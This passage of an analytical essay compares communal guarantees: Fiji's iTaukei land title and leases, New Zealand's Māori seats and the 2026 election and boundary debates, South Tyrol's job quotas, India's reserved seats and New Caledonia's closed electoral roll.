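The number of families that had to leave is uncertain. If all 3,500 leases had belonged to separate families of five, and none had been renewed, about 17,500 people would have lost their farms in those two years, or 5% of the Indo-Fijian population. The real number for those years was lower, since the board renewed some leases and some tenants were iTaukei. Many displaced families moved to informal settlements around the towns. Mahendra Chaudhry's government offered F$28,000 to each displaced farmer.

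The number of cane growers fell from about 22,000 in the mid-1990s to about 12,000 twenty years later. Sugar output fell by about a third between 1996 and 2006, from about 454,000 tonnes to 310,000. Expiring leases contributed to this fall, as did a severe drought and ageing mills. Output then fell by more than half in four years, to 132,000 tonnes in 2010, as the European Union cut its guaranteed price for Fijian sugar by 36% and an upgrade of the mills went badly. Land tenure therefore explains only part of the industry's decline.

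The Reeves commission foresaw the problem. Many people wrongly told it that the Act would expire with the leases, which it blamed on the government giving out too little information. It proposed that all parties negotiate an accord on renewals and keep to it after a change of government, but they never reached one. Changing the Act was also very hard. The 1990 constitution required two-thirds of each House, including 18 of the 24 senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs, and the 1997 constitution also required the consent of chiefs' senators. Either side could block the other's reform, but the leases kept expiring. Unlike the deadlock over taxes in Cyprus, which left the whole state short of money, this one returned the land to its owners.

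### The case against the ban and the owners' replies

A tenant near the end of a lease has little reason to invest. If a drain costs F$5,000 and adds F$700 a year to a farm's income, it pays for itself in just over seven years. A tenant with twelve years left would gain from digging it, but one with five years left would lose F$1,500 unless the landlord renewed the lease or paid compensation. The owners cannot easily make the investment themselves, because they have no right to borrow against the land.

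Owners reply that this is an argument for longer leases, not for sales. They have a good case, since resorts on iTaukei land have attracted investment with leases of up to 99 years. Owners also say that the cap on farm rents made them subsidise the sugar industry, and that a clan that needs its land should be able to take it back. The last point is harder to reconcile with security for tenants, because the longer leases that protect tenants also keep a growing clan off its land for longer.

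The Reeves commission considered whether the ban discriminates by race. It reasoned that the law burdens the owners, who cannot sell or mortgage their land as freeholders can, and does not give them a privilege over other communities. Fiji had entered a reservation to the international convention against racial discrimination to protect its land laws. The commission thought the restriction acceptable because it safeguards indigenous land in the long term. This reasoning is persuasive about the owners, but the commission gave little attention to outsiders, who cannot buy most of the country's land.

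The landowners who wrote to the commission complained mainly about the board. They said it had too much power and kept too much of the rent, and that it should have to follow the owners' wishes when it granted or renewed leases. Tenants asked for longer terms. The board had to serve both groups, and each had reason to think it favoured the other.

### Protection from 1970 to 2026

Fiji's first three constitutions entrenched the land laws by giving the chiefs' senators a veto. The table shows how many of those senators were needed to block a change.

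| Constitution | Consent needed to change the land laws | Chiefs' senators who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Three-quarters of each House, including 6 of the 8 chiefs' senators | 3 |
| 1990 | A majority of all members of each House, including 18 of the 24 | 7 |
| 1997 | Both Houses, including 9 of the 14 | 6 |
| 2013 | An ordinary majority, although the constitution itself protects the title | No Senate |

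The 1990 constitution extended the veto to any bill that "affects" iTaukei land or customs. Reeves, Vakatora and Lal (1996) pointed out in *The Constitution as Supreme Law* that someone charged under a general law on farming practices could argue that the law was invalid because the chiefs' senators had not approved it. They recommended that the Attorney-General certify which bills needed consent and that the Great Council of Chiefs hold the veto directly. Parliament left the veto with the senators in 1997.

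The 2013 constitution bars permanent transfers of iTaukei land except to the state for a public purpose, and the state must return the land to its owners when it no longer needs it. The constitution also protects existing leases. But an ordinary majority can change the laws under which the board manages the land. In 2021 Parliament removed the requirement for the board's consent to some dealings in leases, and in 2023, under a different government, it restored the requirement. These changes affected the owners' control over how others used the land, but not their title to it. Fiji Sun's *Former MP wants indigenous land safeguards restored* (2026) reports that Meli Bogileka, a former MP, told the committee on the current constitution Bill that the 2021 change could shut owners out of decisions about their land for up to 99 years. Siromi Turaga, a committee member, answered that the 2023 law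 had dealt with the problem.

The Bill would bring back a stronger check. Fiji Sun's *Constitution Review 2026* (2026) describes a Senate of 23 members, 14 of them appointed on the advice of the Great Council of Chiefs. Later constitutional amendments would need two-thirds of each House, or three-quarters for entrenched provisions, with no referendum. In the Senate, that means 16 or 18 votes, so eight of these 14 members could block any amendment, and six could block a change to an entrenched provision.

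In September the Cabinet backed constitutional protection for customary land and for *qoliqoli*, the clans' traditional fishing grounds (Fiji Sun, *Cabinet endorses sweeping reforms to 2013 Constitution*, 2026). However, the Bill's preamble omits the 2013 preamble's recognition of iTaukei and Rotuman ownership of iTaukei land (Fiji Sun, *Fiji Constitution Bill puts Christianity, family values among founding values*, 2026). This omission should matter less than the Senate's membership, because the Senate can vote down amendments.

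Clans have weaker rights over water than over land. They hold registered rights to fish in their traditional grounds, but the state owns the seabed. In 2006 Laisenia Qarase's government proposed giving them ownership of it. Hotels objected, and Frank Bainimarama, who later overthrew the government, demanded that it drop the proposal. Bogileka has now asked for the same transfer. Minerals also belong to the state, though landowners have had a right to part of the royalties since 1990. Fiji Sun's *Mineral ownership questioned at Constitution review* (2026) quotes a villager, Sereima Bulouniwasa, who disputed the state's claim and wanted the government to get the original owners' explicit consent before renewing its use of their land.

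Tenants are still worried too. FBC News' *Public pushes major electoral overhaul* (June 2026) reported that Indo-Fijian submissions to the review commission centred on land ownership and leases, while many iTaukei submissions focused on the chiefs' council, indigenous rights and government.

### Why the title outlasted the seats

The motives of the soldiers and their supporters are more useful than the army's make-up for explaining why the land guarantee lasted and the seat rules did not. Every regime that came out of a coup needed iTaukei support and had nothing to gain by touching the clans' land, but rewriting the seat rules let it shape who would govern next. An almost entirely iTaukei army would have made it dangerous for any government to confiscate iTaukei land, but its make-up cannot explain the difference, because the same army had the power to defend the seat rules and instead overthrew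 them.

The ban on selling iTaukei land survived for decades while Indo-Fijians outnumbered the iTaukei. The iTaukei passed half the population only in the 1990s, so becoming the majority cannot be the main reason the ban lasted. Britain protected their title for most of the time they were outnumbered, and after independence the chiefs' senators could veto any change. The iTaukei majority does make the guarantee safer now.

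Indo-Fijians had a reason to accept the title because they could farm the land under lease without owning it. If the guarantee had depended on this access, it should have come under severe strain after 1997, when many tenants lost their farms. The title survived, although by then tenants had little power to challenge it and many people who could emigrate did. Access to the land therefore explains why Indo-Fijians agreed to the guarantee better than why it lasted.

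Indo-Fijian leaders accepted protection for iTaukei land before independence, when Indo-Fijians were about half the population. *Strengthening the Constitutional Foundations*, a chapter of the Reeves report, recounts that these leaders argued in the 1960s that entrenched clauses could adequately protect land and the chiefs' council. They did not accept that protecting iTaukei interests required a permanent iTaukei-led government. Clan ownership of land does not determine who governs, so a party can win an election and hold every ministry without changing who owns the land. Reserving seats for one community, by contrast, reduces the number that others can win.

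A clan's registered title to land also depends less on other people's cooperation than the Cypriot job quota did. Officials from the other community had to keep filling the quota, while the title lasts as long as Parliament does not interfere with it.

Yet the protection of their land did not make iTaukei feel secure about elections. The belief that the land would be at risk unless iTaukei dominated Parliament and government helped the Taukei Movement win support in 1987, despite the chiefs' veto. Many people later told the Reeves commission that this belief was destructive.

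## New Zealand's Māori seats, from a fixed number to a formula

Unlike Fiji, New Zealand has kept its communal roll. Māori, the country's indigenous people, have elected their own members of parliament on it since 1868. For more than a century they had four seats, regardless of how many Māori there were. Since the 1996 election, a formula has set the number of seats based on the size of the Māori population and the share of Māori voters who choose the Māori roll. A simple majority in parliament can change the formula or abolish the seats.

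### Four seats meant to last five years

New Zealand's 1852 constitution gave the vote to men who owned or leased property above a certain value. Most Māori held their land jointly, so few Māori men qualified. After the wars over land in the 1860s, the settlers' parliament passed the Maori Representation Act 1867, which created three Māori seats in the North Island and one for the whole South Island. Every Māori man over 21 could vote in them, while European men without property could not vote until 1879.

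Parliament intended the Act to last five years. Lawmakers expected a new land court to divide communal land into individual titles by then, so that Māori owners could join the ordinary rolls. The court took much longer. Parliament renewed the Act for another five years in 1872 and indefinitely in 1876.

About 50,000 Māori shared the four seats, or 12,500 people per seat. About 250,000 Europeans shared 72 seats, or some 3,500 per seat, and at that rate Māori would have had 14. Settler politicians had a motive to keep the number low because they feared that Māori voters might outnumber settlers in several North Island electorates. The Act therefore limited Māori representation from the start, although it also gave the vote to thousands of men who would not otherwise have had it.

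Māori voters also had worse voting arrangements. European voters got a secret ballot in 1870, but Māori voters had to declare their choice to an official until 1938. They had no electoral roll until 1949 and voted on a different day from everyone else until 1951. In 1892 Māori leaders set up their own parliament, Te Kotahitanga, which met for ten years without winning recognition from the government.

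### The ratio from 1867 to 1993

The table shows how population change affected a share that nobody altered. It uses the census closest to each date, and the earliest population figures are rough.

| Year | Māori share of population | Māori seats | Ratio of seat share to population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 16.7% | 4 of 76 | 0.32 |
| 1896 | 5.7% | 4 of 74 | 0.95 |
| 1972 | 7.9% | 4 of 87 | 0.58 |
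| 1993 | 12.9% | 4 of 99 | 0.31 |

By 1896 four seats were close to a proportional share, because disease, poverty and the loss of land had reduced the Māori population to about 42,000 while immigration had multiplied the European one. In the twentieth century Māori death rates fell and families stayed large, so four seats again became less than a proportional share.

Until 1967 the law barred most Māori from standing in the European seats, which limited Māori to little more than four seats. After that they could stand anywhere, and from 1975 they could also vote in the general seats, so the limit was looser by the last row. The last row also counts everyone who identified as Māori, whereas the 1972 row counts only people with at least half Māori ancestry.

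In 1972 politicians could use official figures to argue that Māori had too few seats or too many. An average Māori seat contained about 56,900 people and an average general seat about 31,700, so by population Māori had little more than half the representation of other New Zealanders. But they were over-represented by enrolled voters. The country had about 1.58 million, or 18,200 per seat, and the four Māori seats together had fewer than the roughly 73,000 voters in four average seats. The Māori rolls were small because nearly half of the Māori population was under 15, the voting age was 20, and many adults had not enrolled.

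Comparing electorates by population was fairer than comparing them by voters, because officials drew the general electorates by total population, including children. Counting voters would have applied a different rule to the Māori seats alone.

### A choice of roll, with and without more seats

In 1975 a Labour government, with Matiu Rata as minister of Māori affairs, changed the law so that anyone of Māori descent could choose either the Māori or the general roll. The number of Māori seats would depend on the population that the Māori roll represented. If every Māori had chosen that roll, the 1971 Māori population would have justified about seven seats of 31,700 people each, the size of a general seat.

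The National Party, led by Robert Muldoon, won the election that November, before the new rule had produced any seats. In 1976 National restored the fixed number of four seats but kept the choice of roll. Labour had held all four Māori seats since 1943, so National had reason to expect that Labour would win any additional ones.

The combination worked badly because a voter who moved to the Māori roll now added to the number of voters in the four seats without helping to create a fifth. The number of seats was far easier to change than in Lebanon or Cyprus, since one parliament could revise it by simple majority, but the next could cancel the revision the same way.

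### The Royal Commission and the Māori reply

In its 1986 report, *Towards a Better Democracy*, a Royal Commission chaired by a judge, John Wallace, recommended mixed-member proportional representation, or MMP. Under MMP, each voter has two votes, one for a local member and one for a party. The party vote determines each party's share of all the seats in the House. A party's local winners count towards that share, and candidates from its list fill the remaining seats.

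The Commission also recommended ending the Māori seats. It thought they had served Māori poorly, because the separate roll let most politicians ignore Māori voters and left a few Māori members isolated in parliament. Under MMP, a Māori vote anywhere in the country would count towards a party's total, so every party would have a reason to seek Māori votes and put Māori candidates on its list. Horowitz and Fiji's Reeves commission made much the same argument for elections in which politicians need votes from other communities. As a safeguard, the Royal Commission proposed exempting parties that mainly represented Māori interests from the 4% of the vote that other parties would need to win list seats.

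At meetings around the country and in submissions, many Māori answered that the seats were a right connected with the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and more than 500 chiefs signed in 1840. They argued that only Māori could agree to give the seats up. They also pointed out that list members owe their places to party officials, whereas Māori voters can dismiss a member for a Māori seat. Many agreed that the seats had achieved too little, but blamed this on the fixed number of seats.

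The government's first bill to introduce MMP followed the Commission and left the seats out. A parliamentary committee put them back after hearing Māori objections, and the Electoral Act 1993 let their number vary. Parliament also raised the threshold to 5% and dropped the exemption for Māori parties. Voters approved MMP in a referendum that November.

Te Ao Māori News' *NZ First accused of race baiting for campaigning on referendum to scrap* (2026) reports that New Zealand First, a nationalist party, cites the Commission's view that proportional voting would remove the original justification for the seats. The Commission did argue that, but its proposal included the missing exemption, which would have let a small Māori party into parliament without winning an electorate. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori party, won about 3% of the party vote in 2023. Without the Māori electorates, the present threshold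 would have kept it out.

### The 1993 formula

The law first estimates how many people the Māori roll represents, including children:

Māori electoral population = people of Māori descent × (Māori voters on the Māori roll / all enrolled Māori voters)

The South Island always has 16 general seats, so officials divide its general electoral population, which leaves out the people represented by the Māori roll, by 16 to get a standard electorate size called the South Island quota. They then divide the Māori electoral population by this quota and round the result to get the number of Māori seats.

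For the 2026 election the Government Statistician used the 2023 census and the rolls of 1 April 2024. The Electoral Commission's *Working out how many electorates there should be* gives a South Island quota of 70,037 people and seven Māori electorates of 74,367 people each. The Māori electoral population was therefore 7 × 74,367, or 520,569, and the calculation was

520,569 / 70,037 = 7.43

The result rounds down to seven. An eighth seat needed a result above 7.5, which meant a Māori electoral population of more than 525,277, and the actual figure was about 4,700 short. New Zealand has about a million people of Māori descent and had about 567,000 enrolled Māori voters in 2023, so each voter counted for roughly 1.8 people in the formula. If about 2,700 more voters had been on the Māori roll instead of the general roll, there would have been an eighth seat.

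The next table shows the effect of that choice in a simplified case with one million people of Māori descent and an unchanged quota.

| Share of Māori voters on the Māori roll | Māori electoral population | Divided by 70,037 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 5.71 | 6 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 7.14 | 7 |
| 55% | 550,000 | 7.85 | 8 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 8.57 | 9 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 14.28 | 14 |

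The quota falls when Māori voters in the South Island join the Māori roll, because the South Island's general population shrinks. This is one reason The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026), which also used later population figures, puts the number of Māori seats at about 16 if all eligible Māori switched to the Māori roll. According to the same article, there could be as many as 20 by 2048.

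The formula gave five seats in 1996, six in 1999 and seven from 2002. It counts everyone, so a young population no longer reduces the number of Māori seats, but it has not settled the old argument about voter numbers. In 2023 an average Māori electorate had about 42,000 enrolled voters and an average general one about 52,000, so Māori-roll voters still have more than their share of seats when measured by enrolment. Measured by population, they have slightly less than their share, with a ratio of 0.94 for 2026. Te Pāti Māori relies on the population measure, although in a parliamentary report it called the 74,367 people in each Māori electorate "voters".

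Rounding also means that a small change in population can add or remove a whole seat. When the formula gave 7.43 seats, this was rounded down to seven, and Māori electorates were about 6% larger in population than the others. Had it given 7.51, there would have been eight Māori electorates, each about 6% smaller than the others.

The choice of roll gives Māori unusual control over how many seats they are guaranteed. Until March 2023 they could switch rolls only during a four-month period every five or six years, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te Pāti Māori says proposed bill suppresses representation* (2026), but now they can switch at most times. Many moved to the Māori roll after a mass march in November 2024 against a bill by ACT, a free-market party, that would have redefined the principles of the Treaty. Political hostility to Māori claims can therefore lead to more Māori seats, if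 the next boundary review comes soon enough to count the people who switched.

### Which rules need a 75% vote

New Zealand has no single written constitution, and parliament can change most laws by simple majority. Section 268 of the Electoral Act protects a short list of provisions, including the voting age, the three-year term of parliament and the rules for dividing the country into general electorates. Changing one of them requires either the votes of 75% of the members of parliament or a majority in a referendum.

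Section 45, which creates the Māori seats, is an ordinary provision and is not on the list. New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026) places the amendments to the general electorates under "reserved provisions" and those to section 45 under "other provisions". The definition of the Māori electoral population is also unprotected, so a simple majority could reduce the number of Māori seats by changing who is counted in it.

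In the 130-member parliament elected in November 2026, changing the rules for general electorates requires 98 votes, while abolishing the Māori seats requires 66. The list of provisions protected by the higher threshold dates from 1956, and no parliament has added the Māori seats to it. In January 2026 the Green Party announced a member's bill to add them. Section 268, which protects the listed provisions, does not protect itself. A bare majority could legally repeal it and then change those provisions, although a government that tried would break a convention that every party has respected since 1956.

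Political bargaining has given the seats protection that the law does not. National campaigned in 2008 on eventually abolishing them, but after the election it wanted the Māori Party (now Te Pāti Māori) as an ally. In return for the party's support, National agreed not to remove the seats without the consent of Māori. In the terms of the bargaining model, the penalty for breaking the promise was losing a partner in government, which mattered only while National wanted that partner.

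### The bill to delay the next review

In March 2026 the government introduced the Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill because it wanted to replace the five-yearly census with annual figures drawn mainly from official records. The current law requires a boundary review after each census, so annual censuses would mean annual reviews. The bill would instead link reviews to every second parliamentary term. The first would start in 2030 and set the boundaries for the 2032 election, so there would still be seven Māori seats at the 2029 election.

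Te Pāti Māori argues that there should already be eight Māori seats. It told the Justice Committee, which examined the bill, that rolls taken at any time from January 2025 would have produced an eighth seat for 2026. The latest enrolment figures support its argument. RNZ's *Highest Māori electorate turnout since MMP began* (2026) reports 331,576 people on the Māori roll out of 604,188 enrolled Māori voters, or 54.9%. With a million people of Māori descent and the old quota, that share gives 7.84 seats, which rounds to eight. If there were only seven electorates, each would have about 78,400 people, and the ratio would be 0.89.

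Te Pāti Māori co-leader Rawiri Waititi expects there to be enough people for nine or ten Māori seats by 2032. This is plausible, but it would take both population growth and some further movement onto the Māori roll. The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* reports that Māori are about 17.5% of the population and a third of the country's children.

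Defeating the bill would not bring an eighth seat in 2029 either. The committee's advisers said that even after an ordinary census in March 2028, the necessary figures would not arrive until around May 2029. A boundary review then takes about eight months, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it. Only a special review using other population data could produce eight seats in 2029. The Green Party says that officials preferred this option and the minister overrode them. According to the committee's report, the ministry had warned that the public and politicians might not trust substitute data, and keeping the boundaries until 2032 reflected the outcome of talks with party leaders.

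Te Pāti Māori calls the delay voter suppression. The evidence for intent is weak, because the census reform gives a separate reason for the timing. But the effect on Māori was foreseeable, and the government did little to find out what Māori thought. The Ministry of Justice's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) states that nobody consulted Māori about the policy and that less frequent reviews could be inconsistent with the Treaty. Only six of the 1,628 submissions supported the bill, by the Green Party's count.

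The bill needs 75% of parliament because it also changes the reserved rules for general electorates. Labour and the Greens oppose it. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) cites an August report in the newspaper The Post that the census changes were unlikely to go further before the election. RNZ still described the boundary bill as before parliament in December, but the new House will have to revive it before it can go further. Labour's 36 members can block it, because the other 94 of the 130 members fall short of 75%. The rule that protects general electorates is therefore also holding up the change to the Māori ones, although it does not prevent their abolition.

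### Four extra seats in a hung parliament

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026. In the final count, the governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist Opportunity party, new to parliament, won seven. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, counts Opportunity separately, which is more accurate than counting it with the left, because the party's leader had agreed to negotiate with National. Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026) includes it with the left and so describes two blocs of 65.

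The House normally has 120 members, but it grows when a party wins more electorates than its party vote entitles it to, because the party keeps the extra seats. New Zealanders call these seats an overhang. Te Pāti Māori won five of the seven Māori electorates with enough party votes for only one seat. It had planned this result. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori voters halted Government's trajectory, says Debbie Ngarewa-Packer* (2026) explains that the party asked supporters to back its local candidates but give their party vote to Labour or the Greens. National won six more seats than its party vote entitled it to, and a donor-funded campaign had urged right-wing voters to split their votes in a similar way.

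The table shows how much the additional seats mattered, assuming that everybody had voted as they did.

| House | Members | Needed for a majority | Coalition seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| As elected | 130 | 66 | 65 |
| Without Te Pāti Māori's four additional seats | 126 | 64 | 65 |
| Without National's six | 124 | 63 | 59 |
| Without either | 120 | 61 | 59 |

The coalition came close to a majority only because of National's overhang, and Te Pāti Māori's overhang kept it from getting one. Each side has therefore been able to complain, correctly, about the other's additional seats.

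Abolishing the Māori seats would probably have removed both overhangs. David Farrar, a centre-right blogger and pollster, estimated from provisional results that if voters on the Māori roll had voted in general electorates, National would have lost nine seats and perhaps four more (Farrar 2026, *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*). National lost two of those nine anyway in the final count, and losing the other seven would have removed its overhang of six. Te Pāti Māori, far below the 5% threshold, would have had no seats. The coalition would then have had 59 or 60 members in a House of 120, still short of a majority.

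### Abolition and retention

ACT's leader, David Seymour, calls the Māori seats the "proximal cause" of the overhang, according to RNZ's *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks* (2026). He says ACT may use coalition talks to ask for a binding referendum, perhaps in November 2027, to settle the rules for the 2029 election. He accepts that the underlying problem with MMP would remain if the seats were abolished. This makes the overhang a weak reason for abolition, particularly since National's was larger. Parliament could instead keep the House at 120 by giving other parties fewer list seats whenever one party had an overhang. The Electoral Commission proposed this in 2012, but no government has adopted it.

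ACT also has an older argument, unrelated to the overhang. Its deputy leader, Brooke van Velden, said in February that everybody is equal before the law and that seats based on ethnicity are wrong. Seymour thinks a separate roll creates division and says Māori would still vote and win seats without one. New Zealand First's leader, Winston Peters, says the seats have served their purpose because MMP has raised Māori representation. His deputy, Shane Jones, also says Te Pāti Māori's conduct in parliament has discredited the seats.

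Good evidence supports the claim about representation. RNZ's *Former Te Pāti Māori co-leader Te Ururoa Flavell slams ACT's Māori seats* (2026) reports that Māori make up 26% of the incoming members and 17% of the population, a ratio of about 1.5. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) counts 36 members of Māori descent on preliminary results. Without the seven from the Māori electorates, there would still have been 29, or about 22% of the House. If the aim is to have enough Māori members, New Zealand no longer needs reserved seats.

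Supporters of the seats want members who answer to Māori. Labour's Willie Jackson, himself a list member, told RNZ that list members do not necessarily do so, while the Māori seats guarantee that Māori interests come first. Waititi describes the seats as an independent Māori voice. The 1986 argument about incentives has not persuaded supporters because a National or ACT member of Māori descent may vote for policies that most voters on the Māori roll reject. Their case is strongest for Māori who choose that roll, a little over half of enrolled Māori voters, since the others have chosen to be represented through the general seats.

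Te Pāti Māori also argues from the Treaty that the seats let the Crown honour its obligations, and that abolishing them would leave the Crown no authority to govern. Few New Zealand lawyers would accept the second claim as current law, because the courts treat parliament as sovereign. As a political claim, it resembles the Turkish Cypriot reply to Makarios that the state rests on an agreement between two peoples, which neither can rewrite alone.

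A referendum would put that disagreement to an electorate in which Māori are a small minority. The law does not require one, and in February van Velden preferred to abolish the seats by an ordinary Act. Seymour later preferred a referendum, perhaps because he wanted public backing. A national majority could confirm that most New Zealanders oppose the seats, but it could not show that Māori had agreed to lose them. For many Māori, that agreement has been the central issue since 1986. Jackson predicts hundreds of thousands of protesters if abolition goes ahead, more than marched in 2024.

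### Government talks in December 2026

The three coalition parties hold 65 seats, so they could not pass a referendum law alone even if National agreed. Te Ao Māori News (2026) lists Opportunity's policies as honouring existing Treaty settlements and holding a national conversation about the Treaty's place in the constitution. Neither policy commits the party to keeping the Māori seats, but a referendum designed to abolish them would fit poorly with that conversation.

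The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November after dropping his campaign promise not to work with her party. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. Luxon remains caretaker prime minister in the meantime. Parliament must meet by 14 January unless recounts delay the formal return of the results (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026).

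On 1 December The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power* reported that the Iwi Chairs Forum, which represents 94 tribal organisations, had urged Labour to form a government with the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and New Zealand First, which together have 70 seats. Māori-seat members would have to govern with New Zealand First, which had just campaigned for a referendum on abolishing those seats. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, said his party's position had not changed. By 2 December no parties had announced an agreement, and Seymour had said only that ACT might demand a referendum.

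## Quotas that are recounted, closed to newcomers or given an end date

New Zealand uses a formula to adjust the number of Māori seats as the population changes, but a simple majority in parliament can abolish the seats. South Tyrol counts its communities and divides public jobs among them in proportion to their size. India adjusts its reserved seats to the census, but they expire unless parliament renews them. New Caledonia has closed its provincial electoral roll to most people who arrived after 1998. Burundi keeps fixed shares for Hutu and Tutsi, and its constitution requires a review of whether to end them.

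### South Tyrol divides jobs by declaration

Italy took South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, when nearly everyone there spoke German. According to the Province of Bolzano's *Autonomy*, Mussolini encouraged many people from southern Italy to move there in the 1920s and 1930s. For decades, Italian speakers held most of the state jobs. The autonomy statute of 1972 divided those jobs in proportion to the size of the German, Italian and Ladin groups (Ladin is a Romance language of a few Alpine valleys). Later rules gave state offices thirty years to reach the quota.

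About every ten years, citizens living in the province declare anonymously which group they belong to. Those who feel they belong to none can say so, but must still choose a group to be counted with. The table uses the 2024 results, and the changes since 2011, from *Italiener legen im Pustertal zu*, a report by the South Tyrolean news site Stol.

| Group | 2011 count | 2024 count | Jobs per 1,000, old shares | Jobs per 1,000, new shares |
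|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69.41% | 68.61% | 694 | 686 |
| Italian | 26.06% | 26.98% | 261 | 270 |
| Ladin | 4.53% | 4.41% | 45 | 44 |

Suppose an office of 1,000 people matches the 2011 shares exactly and loses 5% of each group's staff in a year. Italian speakers held 13 of the 50 vacant posts. If the office gives 22 of the posts to Italian speakers, 27 to German speakers and one to a Ladin speaker, it meets the new quota within the year. The Cypriot civil service would have needed years to reach its 30%. Just before the new count, the Italian speakers' old quota was still 0.97 times their share of the population.

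The rule has also followed a much larger change in the population. Italian speakers were about a third of the population in 1971, and their quota has since shrunk by nearly a fifth without any change to the statute. Many of them resented it. In 1985 the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement became the largest party on the city council of Bolzano, the provincial capital, where most people speak Italian.

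The usual complaint is that people declare whichever language group benefits them. If few German speakers apply relative to the number of public jobs reserved for them, perhaps because private employers pay them well, the German quota is easier to get into. For example, if 100 German-group applicants compete for 69 jobs and 80 Italian-group applicants compete for 27, their chances are 69% and 34%. A bilingual applicant from a mixed family would then have a better chance by declaring as German.

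Such a choice need not distort the count, because job applicants use a separate, named declaration, which a court keeps in a sealed envelope. People can change this declaration only after five years, and the change takes effect after a further delay. But the division of provincial funds depends on the count (Stol, *So verändert sich das Verhältnis der Sprachgruppen*), so party leaders have a reason to urge everyone in a mixed family to declare for their side.

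Nobody knows how common strategic declarations are. No official tests whether a declaration is true, and the law treats the declared group as the person's group. The provincial statistics office, ASTAT, runs a separate survey of how people use their languages. The latest edition, *Barometro linguistico dell'Alto Adige* (2025), describes the count of declarations as serving mainly administrative purposes, namely setting the quota. Comparing the survey with the count could reveal a large mismatch, but this would not show that declarations were strategic, because someone with a German mother tongue can sincerely declare as Italian.

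Some people object to declaring a language group at all. Alexander Langer, a Green politician who campaigned against dividing the province by language, refused to declare one, so officials barred him from standing for mayor of Bolzano in 1995. Eurac Research's *Autonomy Report* (2025) describes a society more diverse than the three recognised groups, although citizens still obtain their rights under the autonomy by declaring one of them.

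### India's seats expire unless parliament renews them

India's constitution reserves seats in the lower house for the Scheduled Castes and for the Scheduled Tribes, a legal category covering many of the country's indigenous peoples. In each state, each group's share of the seats must match its share of the population as nearly as possible. The latest redrawing of constituencies, in 2008, raised the number of seats from 79 to 84 for the Scheduled Castes and from 41 to 47 for the Scheduled Tribes.

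| Group | Seats out of 543 | Share of seats | Share of population, 2011 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 84 | 15.5% | 16.6% | 0.93 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 47 | 8.7% | 8.6% | 1.01 |

Recounts are less regular than the rule suggests. The 2008 numbers come from the 2001 census, and the constitution prevents any adjustment until the first census after 2026. Each state's total number of seats is still based on the 1971 census, because parliament did not want to punish states that had slowed their population growth. In 2025 the government set 1 March 2027 as the reference date for the next census, so that census could supply the new figures. The gap between the two groups' seats and their population shares is small today only because those shares have changed slowly.

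The constitution also provided, in 1950, that the reservation would lapse after ten years, by which time its drafters hoped the groups would no longer need it. Parliament has extended it seven times, always by ten years, and it now runs to January 2030. Each extension takes a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each house and the approval of half the state legislatures. Just over a third of the members voting in either house could therefore end the reservation by rejecting its renewal, whereas in Cyprus even a unanimous House could not lawfully end the Turkish Cypriot quota.

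The last extension, in December 2019, passed with no votes against it in either house. The government did not include the seats for Anglo-Indians, people of mixed European and Indian descent. Since 1950 the president had been able to nominate up to two of them to the lower house, but that provision ended in January 2020. The law minister told parliament that the 2011 census had found only 296 Anglo-Indians in India. Community organisations called the figure absurd and put the community's size in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

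Even the highest of those estimates would not have given Anglo-Indians much political weight. The Scheduled Castes and Tribes had about 305 million people in 2011 and also vote in unreserved constituencies, so a party that let their seats lapse would risk losing elections all over the country. The large parties also lose little by renewing the seats, because voters of every community elect the members and so most of the winners are those parties' nominees. The Anglo-Indian members had no constituency and owed their places to the government that nominated them, so they had little to bargain with.

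The expiry clause also made the Anglo-Indian seats easier to end, since no member had to propose abolishing them. The community could have defeated an abolition bill by embarrassing its sponsors, but with an expiry date it had to persuade a government to extend the seats. For a large group the deadline is close to a formality, which is one reason opponents of reservation challenged the repeated extensions in the Supreme Court. In 2023 a five-judge bench agreed to examine the challenge.

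### New Caledonia closes the roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, protects its indigenous people, the Kanak, without reserving seats for them. Kanak were 41% of the population in 2019. Four years of violence over independence in the 1980s led to the Matignon agreements of 1988 and then the Nouméa Accord of 1998, signed by France, the independence movement FLNKS (the Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front) and the loyalists, who want to remain French. The accord limited voting in provincial elections to long-term residents. The provincial assemblies supply the members of the territory's Congress, which makes local laws and elects the government.

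The parties disagreed over what the accord meant. Loyalists thought it set a ten-year residence test, which each newcomer could eventually pass. The FLNKS thought that only people who had arrived by 1998, and their descendants, could ever qualify. A constitutional amendment in 2007 adopted the FLNKS reading. The European Court of Human Rights had already accepted the ten-year test in *Py v. France* (2005), because it found that local circumstances justified the test as part of a transition towards self-determination.

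The closed roll leaves out a growing share of French citizens there, about 7.5% of registered voters in 1999 and 19% in 2023. If Kanak were 40% of all voters and the rule excluded 19%, none of them Kanak, then Kanak would be 40/81 of the provincial roll, or 49%. The true figure is probably lower, because the Kanak population is younger and the rule has shut out some Kanak as well. The distribution of seats also favors the Kanak. The mainly loyalist South has about 75% of the population but 32 of the 54 seats in Congress, a ratio of seat share to population share of 0.79. The ratio for the mostly Kanak North and Loyalty Islands is 1.63, almost the same as for Turkish Cypriots in 1960.

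#### The 2024 bill and the Bougival agreement

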